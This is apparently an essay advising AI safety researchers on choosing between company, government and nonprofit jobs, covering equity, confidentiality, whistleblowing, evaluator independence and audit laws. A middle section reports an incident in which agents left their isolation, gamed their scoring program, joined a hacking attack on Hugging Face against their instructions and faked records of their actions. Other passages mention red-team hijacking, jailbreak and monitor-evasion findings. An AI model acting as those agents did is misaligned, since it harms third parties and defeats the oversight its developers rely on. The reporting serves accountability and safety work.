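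Pledging shares to charity removes much of an employee's personal gain, but she may care about the charity as much as about her own money. Anthropic has matched some early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. With that match, an evaluator who pledged half of her $1 million in equity would direct $2 million to charity. If the company also paid its match in shares, a 20% fall in the share price would cost the charity $400,000, twice the $200,000 she would have lost without the pledge.

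Refusing the shares avoids that problem but costs the researcher a lot of money. Carlsmith objected that expecting safety staff to refuse them would amount to a pay cut and push some strong researchers towards making models more capable. This is a good argument against cutting only safety staff's pay, but it doesn't apply if the company replaces the shares with cash of equal value.

When Carlsmith announced his move, a reader challenged him on this point, arguing that anyone evaluating Claude's character should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose huge sums if they conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but said the shares were worth too much to turn down casually, both for what he could donate and for his own security, family and freedom to choose later work. He decided to accept them for now and give them up later if his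 role or his view of the downsides changed. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

That plan is reasonable for someone with little say over releases, but the shares may already have influenced them by the time they decide. A firmer plan would set the conditions beforehand, for example with a promise to sell as many shares as possible before taking any job that includes approving releases.

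Another reader saw an advantage in keeping some shares. An employee who argues for a delay can then tell colleagues that it will cost everyone money, including the person proposing it. But the public is more likely to believe an employee who owns no shares, because many people assume that AI companies talk about extinction to attract investors.

### Confidentiality and approval to publish

Almost every company requires its staff to keep trade secrets, such as how it trains a model. Safety staff have good reason to support this, since a leaked method could help a more careless developer. It becomes a problem when a company defines confidential information so broadly that it covers anything an employee learns at work. An evaluator might then be unable to reveal that a model had failed a test, even after the model is released. The dispute between Korbak and OpenAI over what he could discuss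 with METR is a good reason to settle what an employee may disclose before starting the job.

Companies also commonly review research before staff publish it. A reviewer may remove instructions for building a weapon, or a result that would embarrass the company, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. Long delays can do as much damage as refusals, because a paper approved after nine months may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

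Carlsmith negotiated narrower restrictions. He needs Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his own work there, such as the document on how Claude should behave. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He also agreed to keep the communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. He still expected social pressure, confidential information and lack of time to make writing somewhat harder, and said he would see being unable to write as a strong reason to leave.

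He was in a good position to ask for this because he had written publicly about AI for years and Anthropic wanted to hire him. A recent graduate may get only the standard agreement. But a company would give up little by offering his terms to everyone, since it would still control the information it most needs to protect.

### Exit agreements and restrictions after leaving

A non-disparagement term bars a person from criticising the company, even with true statements that reveal no secrets. The contract a new employee signs might not include it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

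Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company dropped it and released most former staff from their promises. Anthropic acknowledged that July that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them. These are past practices, but they show why reading the offer letter isn't enough. OpenAI's power over vested equity came from separate documents that few new employees would have studied.

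A company that controls when its staff can sell their shares can quietly pressure former staff by excluding them from a sale. This matters less at Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly, but it still matters at OpenAI, which has yet to list.

Restrictions on later work depend mostly on where the employee lives. California refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements, which forbid people to join a rival, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually move straight from Anthropic to OpenAI. British courts enforce them if they are reasonable. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while paying them. A year away from frontier models makes a researcher's knowledge much less current. Candidates in Britain should ask whether the restriction would cover jobs at AISI or a nonprofit evaluator.

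### Whistleblower protection

Since January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, has protected employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken this law or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A contract can't take this right away. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

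SB 53 would probably protect an evaluator who told the attorney general that her company had hidden a dangerous test result. It wouldn't protect her if she gave the result to a newspaper or posted it online, and it may not protect an engineer who makes models more capable at all. Other California law protects almost any employee who tells the government about a suspected breach of the law, but a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that no federal law in the United States regulates AI models.

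Anthropic's staff gained a further protection when the company listed its shares, because federal law bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If a company told investors that it tested every model before release but secretly skipped the tests, the law would protect an employee who reported the false statement, even if skipping the tests was legal. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

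Each of these laws protects only some reports, and someone who makes a mistake can lose their job. Anyone thinking of reporting their employer should talk to an employment lawyer first, and should not copy confidential files without advice.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". For three years he had worked not on safety but on pretraining, which makes models more capable. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but feared that it would.

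Coxon said he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. Giving up the shares made his warning more credible, because he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. He still held OpenAI equity, which would probably lose value in the industry-wide slowdown he favours but might gain value from trouble at Anthropic alone. Since he criticised both companies, the OpenAI shares are a poor explanation for what he said.

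Senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

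Senior people at Anthropic can evidently say in public that the technology might cause human extinction. Their statements are weaker evidence that an employee could criticise the company when its leaders disagreed. Amodei had signed a call in July for Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, so Hubinger and Marks were not contradicting him. A harder test would be a junior employee calling a new model unsafe on the day of its release, or opposing the company's lobbying on a particular bill. Coxon's case isn't such a test either, because he had already resigned.

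### Drift of opinion among colleagues

People who spend most of their time with colleagues may gradually come to share their views. The Anthropic employee who downplayed the influence of equity thought this social influence was far stronger, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco changed a person's outlook at least ten times as much as equity did. Carlsmith also worried about being influenced by colleagues. He had published his main views on AI before joining, so he and others can compare his later opinions with them, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed. But he made no promise to keep his views from moving closer to his colleagues', since some of their views might be right.

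There is little sign that working at Anthropic makes people think AI is safe. Hubinger's estimate of the risk is high, and Coxon grew worried enough to leave. Employees are more likely to drift towards believing that the company must keep building dangerous technology because its rivals would be worse. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff think this way, and that fear of OpenAI and China, which sometimes felt excessive, helped to justify going ahead. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

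The belief that the AI industry would be worse without a particular company may be true even if it is convenient for that company. Many employees also held it before they joined, as Carlsmith did about Anthropic. People who stop believing it are more likely to leave, which would make the remaining staff look unanimous even if the company had persuaded nobody. To measure how the job changes people's views, someone would have to ask the same people before they joined and again a few years later. Candidates can track their own views by writing down which company decisions would make them resign, giving the list to a friend who works elsewhere, and going through it together every six months.

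### Appearing to endorse the company

Carlsmith didn't want outsiders to take his move to Anthropic as a sign that the company was safe. In his announcement, he said that he felt better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but that it had a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction.

The response to Coxon suggests people pay attention to insiders' choices. His posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI, by paddo's count. But a dramatic departure attracts far more attention than an ordinary appointment, and view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

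A whole safety team may do more for the company's reputation than any one recruit, especially if the company sounds less worried than its staff. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing for investors mentions the risk of extinction only briefly and plays down the danger. An investor who knew that the company employed many safety researchers but had read nothing they wrote might conclude that they had the problem under control. Hubinger's public statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence corrects that impression. Safety researchers might do harm by lending the company credibility, and freedom to speak reduces that harm only if they use it.

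### Questions to ask and terms to request in writing

A candidate has the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and accepting it. Even a company that won't discuss pay may be flexible about other terms, as Carlsmith found.

| Subject | Question to ask | Term to request |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | When can staff sell, and who can stop a sale? | Permission to set up a preset trading plan as soon as the first shares vest |
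| Vested equity | Can the company cancel it, buy it back or exclude former staff from sales? | Confirmation that public criticism will never affect it |
| Leaving with options | How long do former staff have to buy their shares? | Several years, since many companies allow only 90 days |
| Confidentiality | Whom may staff tell about a safety problem? | A list that includes regulators and any outside evaluators the job involves |
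| Publication | Who approves papers, and on what grounds can they refuse? | A decision within 30 days, and freedom to write on other subjects in a personal capacity |
| Exit agreement | What does the company ask departing staff to sign? | A copy of it now, and a promise not to add a non-disparagement term |
| Later work | Does any restriction cover governments or nonprofits? | An exemption for both |
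| Publicity | Does the company use researchers' names to promote itself? | A right to refuse |

The answers about vested equity and the exit agreement matter most because they determine what an employee would lose by leaving and speaking out. It is worth paying an employment lawyer to read the equity plan as well as the offer letter. A future manager may be sincere in giving spoken assurances, but could have left by the time the employee needs them honored.

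## What government and nonprofit jobs can achieve, and what limits them

People who work outside a frontier company can't change its models. Their findings make a difference only if the company chooses to fix the problem, or a regulator or public pressure forces it to. The EU AI Office can give companies orders, but AISI, CAISI and nonprofits such as METR need a company's permission to study its unreleased models. Still, government testers have found flaws that companies then fixed, and METR has publicly disagreed with a company that gave it access.

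### From a finding to a safer model

Suppose an evaluator at a public testing institute finds that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. To find this, she needed enough time to test a version close to the one the company will sell. Her managers then have to pass on the result without softening it, and someone at the company has to retrain the model, add a filter or delay the release.

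Any of these steps can fail. The company may give her access only a week before the launch, when retraining would disrupt its plans. A minister who wants the company to build a data centre may prefer her to keep quiet. An evaluator inside the company gets access more easily, but still has to persuade someone to act.

| Employer | Access to unreleased models | What it can do if a company ignores a finding |
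|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Legal powers, which are weaker before a model goes on sale | Order changes, restrict sales in the EU and fine the company |
| AISI | Voluntary | Advise ministers and publish |
| CAISSI | Voluntary | Advise the administration, though it has stopped publishing |
| METR and other nonprofits | Voluntary | Publish what the access agreement allows, and brief politicians |

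### The EU AI Office's legal powers

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes the EU's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI. The Office gained that authority on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a company and, if these don't settle whether the company is obeying the rules, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require new safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

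These powers can work without a fine, because a company that expects an inspection has a reason to fix its faults first. They also make lawyers unusually important, because the Office can act on an evaluator's alarming finding only if a lawyer can connect it to one of the Act's obligations.

The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some of the worst incidents happen at that stage. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI described the model that mainly drove the break-in as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The Office's authority over such a model is doubtful. Companies can also challenge the Office's decisions in court, and it has few staff for such disputes.

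### What voluntary testing has changed

In the best-documented American example, from 2025, OpenAI gave testers at CAISSI (then called CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. By OpenAI's account, published that September, the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

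Anthropic reported a larger change in the same month. American and British government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. Anthropic said this led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique.

Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish, and neither describes a government test that delayed a launch. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, since customers would not want to buy an agent that strangers could take over. Voluntary testing would be much less likely to work if the testers concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell, because the company could reject their conclusion and not invite them back.

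Unlike outside researchers and most company staff, government testers with the right clearance can learn from intelligence agencies which attacks hostile states are attempting, and check whether a model would make those attacks easier.

### CAISSI's troubles in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in four months. The government hired one in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

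By August the centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

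Some critics worry that the administration will alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget. In September, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply. It could give CAISI that job or leave it out.

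The halt in publication matters more to someone thinking of joining than the lack of a director. An evaluator can do good work under an acting director, but if nobody outside the government can read the results, the public can't press a company to respond to them, and the evaluator will have little to show a future employer. New federal staff are also the easiest to dismiss, as the cuts planned at NIST in 2025 showed.

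A job at CAISSI can still be useful. OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent after the centre reported them privately, and the centre is so small that one good evaluator makes up a large part of its expertise. The job would suit someone who wants to find flaws for companies to repair, or to inform the White House directly, and who could cope with losing it at short notice. It would be a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to tell the public what the models can do. Candidates should ask who approves the reports that go to companies, whether anyone has held one back, and how long the post is funded for.

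### Ethics rules on shares and changing jobs

It is a crime for a US federal employee to work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. Small holdings are exempt, generally up to $15,000 of a listed company's shares if the matter involves that company specifically.

An engineer who leaves Anthropic for CAISSI in January 2027 with $1 million in shares can't test Claude until she has sold almost all of them. She may also have to avoid testing rival models if the results could move Anthropic's share price. Selling could take months because of the lock-up, so CAISSI might have to test Claude without her expertise during that time.

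Capital gains tax is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a regular employee can postpone it if the government requires the sale. To do so, she needs to get a certificate of divestiture before selling and put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds. Special government employees, such as members of the proposed reserve corps, can't get this certificate.

Even after selling their shares, federal employees should normally stay out of matters involving a company they left within the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Their agency can make an exception.

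The rules on leaving government are looser than many people expect. An evaluator who starts negotiating for a job at OpenAI must stop working on matters that affect the company, but she can then take the job and start research there immediately. She may never represent OpenAI before the government on a specific case she worked on as an official, and senior officials are also banned from lobbying their old agency for one year. These rules do little to stop an evaluator from going easy on a company because she hopes to apply there next year.

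Britain and the EU can restrict the jobs officials take after leaving government. British civil servants may need approval for new jobs for up to two years after they leave, depending on their seniority and work, and the government can impose a waiting period. EU staff have to report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

### Why Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR

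Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Josh Engels made the same move from Google DeepMind in September.

Benton explained his decision on 11 September, three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He argued that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Many of his colleagues at Anthropic were terrified of what they were building, but felt trapped because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck, though he did not single the company out.

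Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win. He is optimistic that people can build the technical means to do this, but he thinks political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that might break antitrust law by agreeing to restrain themselves together. He doubts that political will can develop while only the companies can see what their newest systems do. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies have more reason to address the risks.

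His argument applies even to people with good jobs at careful companies, because they can't stop a competitor from building something worse. But his plan takes more steps to work, since METR has to discover something important and be free to publish it, and then voters and governments have to respond. People who think the main danger is the race between companies have good reason to follow him, while those who think it is a technical problem in the models may do more good by staying.

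### METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can do when a company cooperates. Two METR staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, such as whether the agents had tried to hide their actions and how they had reasoned.

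OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. They began with about 285 transcripts of what the agents had done and ended with about 1,300, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also received 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission, interviewed nine researchers, and used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing for free.

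They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, many of them impossible, and the agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring program worked. They knew the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. Around 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes were small tests, but they are a serious warning because companies use such records to monitor their agents.

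The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether its planned repairs would work. It also excluded everything after 13 July, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued beyond that date. The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse much of it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had sometimes lied.

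The investigators published 91 pages the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said their work had informed its analysis, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate in September. So the public learned much more about why the agents acted as they did than it otherwise might have. But unlike an OpenAI employee, the investigators could not stay to see whether the company's fixes worked.

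Outsiders have also tested safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Such a job could suit someone who likes attacking systems, because it offers some of the usefulness of a company job along with an outsider's freedom to publish.

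### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported that the team's six members have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

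Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR can describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it considers them justified.

These terms are much better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to block publication. Anthropic did not use that right or ask for redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

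Greater access came with more secrecy. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a wider right than the one it had announced in October. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

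METR used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check this fully because much of the evidence is secret. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

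Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. In 2012 about 110 examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase, The New York Times reported, or roughly one for every 2,400 employees. METR's team of six has about one person for every 900 Anthropic employees, so it isn't small by that standard. But bank examiners have legal powers, and even they missed the trades that cost JPMorgan more than $6 billion that year.

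### How independent the nonprofits are

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last problem is the most serious. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may be risking next year's access, and would know this even if the company made no threat.

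METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. But there are far more accountants to choose from than people in AI safety, many of whom have studied, worked or lived together. A rule excluding everyone with friends at Anthropic would exclude many of the people who could do the work.

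Narrower rules would be more practical. One attempt is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company being assessed, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps would be fairly easy to close. Until then, evaluators can publicly promise to wait, say, two years before taking a job at any company they have assessed.

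#### Where the money comes from

METR, which refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay 35 people $400,000 each for five years. It used to depend more on single large gifts. In 2024 it received about $17 million through a philanthropic collaboration, as its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced.

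Other nonprofits rely heavily on Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant and has Coefficient Giving as a funder. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October, according to Epoch's *Funders* page. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several organisations might have to cut jobs at once. Candidates should ask how many months of salaries a nonprofit could pay from its reserves and what share of its income comes from its largest donor.

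Stan also reports that the next wave of money for AI safety depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. A nonprofit whose donors hold AI shares has a milder version of the conflict of interest that company employees face, because a report that lowered share prices could shrink its future donations. This conflict matters more for an evaluator than for a basic research group.

Some organisations accept money directly from company staff. Fortune (2026) reported in January that donors to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, included current and former employees of frontier companies, but no executives. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said these donors "would love to see more accountability". His explanation is plausible, and AVERI's standards apply to the whole industry.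 The same donations would be harder to defend at an organisation that had to decide whether the donors' employer passed an audit.

Security is also a weakness of small organisations. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But a nonprofit that holds the secrets of several frontier companies is an attractive target, and its security team is much smaller than theirs.

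### Audit laws and the shortage of auditors

Laws could give outsiders a right of access to AI companies, which now depends on the companies' permission. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a growing consensus for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that would regularly audit the companies. Supporters mostly want private or nonprofit auditors because they expect a government agency to be too slow and too exposed to politics to test models that change every few months.

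| Law or bill | What auditors would check | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Whether companies keep their own safety promises | Passed in July |
| Mass Wins Act, Massachusetts | The same, every year, plus the catastrophic risks of models about every four months | Legislators are negotiating the final text |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Whether the largest companies' precautions are good enough | Introduced, but unlikely to pass in this Congress |

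Audits under the Illinois law check whether a company kept its promises, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let an auditor find that one of the largest companies took too few precautions even if it kept its promises. The Massachusetts bill would give auditors advance access to models and the power to question companies. Ben Snyder of Encode, an advocacy group, calls the bill stronger than any AI safety regulation now in force.

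Companies that signed the White House accord, including Anthropic, also voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in this deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements.

Too few people can do all this. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions or the related ones about corporate governance. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an impossible one.

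Putting a six-person team like METR's at Anthropic in each of five companies would take 30 evaluators, almost as many people as METR employs. The evaluations every four months in Massachusetts would probably require more people. Money is a smaller problem. AVERI budgeted $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, 100 auditors would cost $46 million a year, less than METR alone raised in six months.

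Most people who already have the skills to audit AI companies work at those companies. An IVO that hired them would gain expertise, but its auditors would have friends at the companies and own shares in them. Requiring a long waiting period before they could join an IVO would worsen the shortage of auditors. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until there were enough IVOs. That could make CAISSI's staff much more important, if Congress also funded the work.

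Even a fully staffed IVO would struggle with some of its work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, argues that AI needs auditors like those in other industries, who review confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026, written in a personal capacity). Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

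Cotra is right about the hardest questions, but auditors could already check simpler ones, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, who can copy a model's weights, and whether the emergency shutdown works. Security specialists and experienced auditors could learn to do this fairly quickly. Judging whether a model is trustworthy will need researchers who can invent better tests. A job at METR or AISI is good preparation for that work, even if none of the bills pass.

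Anyone considering a job at an IVO should find out who chooses and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor could likewise replace it after a bad report.

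## How to compare two offers by the difference you would make

An important job can be one that many people would do equally well. Suppose a frontier company needs someone on call every night to shut down any model that escapes. If five equally good engineers want the job, the public is just as safe whichever of them takes it. One of those engineers may do more good in a less important job at a nonprofit if nobody else will take it.

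Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. It depends on replaceability, which is how much of the person's work someone else would have done. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the usual example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, another surgeon would probably have performed many of them, so her counterfactual impact is probably less than 100 lives saved.

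### The formula, with invented numbers

The difference a researcher makes by taking a job is:

*her work there − her replacement's work there + her replacement's work elsewhere*

Her replacement is whoever the employer would hire if she declined. The last term is included because, by accepting the job, she frees that person to do something else.

In this example, a researcher has offers from a frontier company and a nonprofit. At the company, she would produce 10 units of useful safety work a year, and the runner-up, who would get the job if she declined, would produce 9. At the nonprofit, she would produce only 6, but the post would stay empty if she declined because the nonprofit has found nobody else suitable. We assume for now that the runner-up would do no other safety work if the company rejected him.

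She would make a difference of 1 at the company and 6 at the nonprofit, so she should join the nonprofit, even though the company's job is worth more. If she does, she produces 6 and the runner-up produces 9 at the company, for a total of 15, compared with 10 if she joins the company.

If the company instead hires everyone above a certain standard, with no fixed number of vacancies, it will hire the runner-up whether or not she joins, so nobody replaces her. Her difference at the company then rises from 1 to 10, and the company becomes the better choice, with a total of 19 against 15.

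The runner-up's other options can also change which offer she should take. If the company has one vacancy and the runner-up would otherwise produce 4 units at AISI, her difference at the company is 10 − 9 + 4 = 5, which is below the nonprofit's 6. If he would produce 7 at AISI, her difference at the company is 8, and she should join it. If he would instead take the nonprofit post she turned down and produce 5 there, their combined output would be 15 whichever job she took, so she could choose the one she liked better.

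| Offer | Her work | Replacement's work there | Replacement's work elsewhere | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, post otherwise empty | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Company, one vacancy | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Company, hires everyone above its standard | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Company, one vacancy, runner-up produces 4 at AISI | 10 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Company, one vacancy, runner-up produces 7 at AISI | 10 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

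80,000 Hours rejects the excuse that a harmful job is acceptable because someone else would do the harm anyway. It argues that an offer is a reason to think the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and would therefore do more harm if the work is harmful. Most moral theories also hold people responsible for harm that would have happened without them, such as shooting someone whom a hitman was about to shoot.

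### Finding out whether anyone would replace you

Most hiring falls somewhere between filling a single vacancy and taking everyone good enough, which is called threshold hiring. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) estimates how many extra jobs are created when one more person enters a field. The estimate is close to zero where a rule fixes the number of places, as in medical schools. In banking it is probably less than half a job, because a newcomer lowers wages very slightly and people with transferable skills leave for other work. Charity staff are less likely to leave over pay, so the figure there may be between a half and one. It is close to one for a very specialised employer that uses threshold hiring. These are informed guesses, since economists have measured very few individual industries.

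Suppose there is a 50% chance that hiring her at the company in the example shuts out someone like the runner-up. Her replacement's expected work is then 4.5 units, so the difference she would make is 5.5 units, slightly less than at the nonprofit. The company is the better choice if that chance is below about 44%. She therefore needs only a rough idea of whether replacement is likely.

The evidence is mixed on whether an extra recruit increases the amount of work a company gets done. 80,000 Hours argues that the companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, so an extra recruit probably does. But a rich company can still limit its safety posts. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that some large, established organisations could have taken on more people but had no approval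 for extra posts. Job advertisements don't settle the question either. Epoch AI points out that a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none.

The simplest test is to ask the hiring manager what the employer will do if the candidate declines. A manager who wants her to accept has a reason to exaggerate, so it helps to ask about facts as well:

- How long has the post been open?
- What happened the last time someone turned down an offer from this team?
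- How many people can the team hire this year, and how many has it hired already?

A funded post that has been open for nine months probably has no strong runner-up. METR's shortage of staff despite its funding is similar evidence. But if a post has been open that long because nobody has approved its budget, the delay is evidence only of slow administration.

#### How much weaker the runner-up is

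Strong competition for a job doesn't show that the person hired is replaceable. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated applicants in a spreadsheet. When ability was distributed like height, the two best applicants in a large pool were only about 0.3 standard deviations apart. When it was distributed more like income, with a few people far ahead of the rest, the best applicant's lead grew as more people applied.

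But when an employer hired ten people at once, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the best two, even with the income-like spread. Someone who narrowly gets into a large intake is therefore very easy to replace, even if the employer would struggle to replace its best recruit. The simulation can't show which spread of ability is realistic for AI safety, and mistakes in judging applicants would shrink all the gaps.

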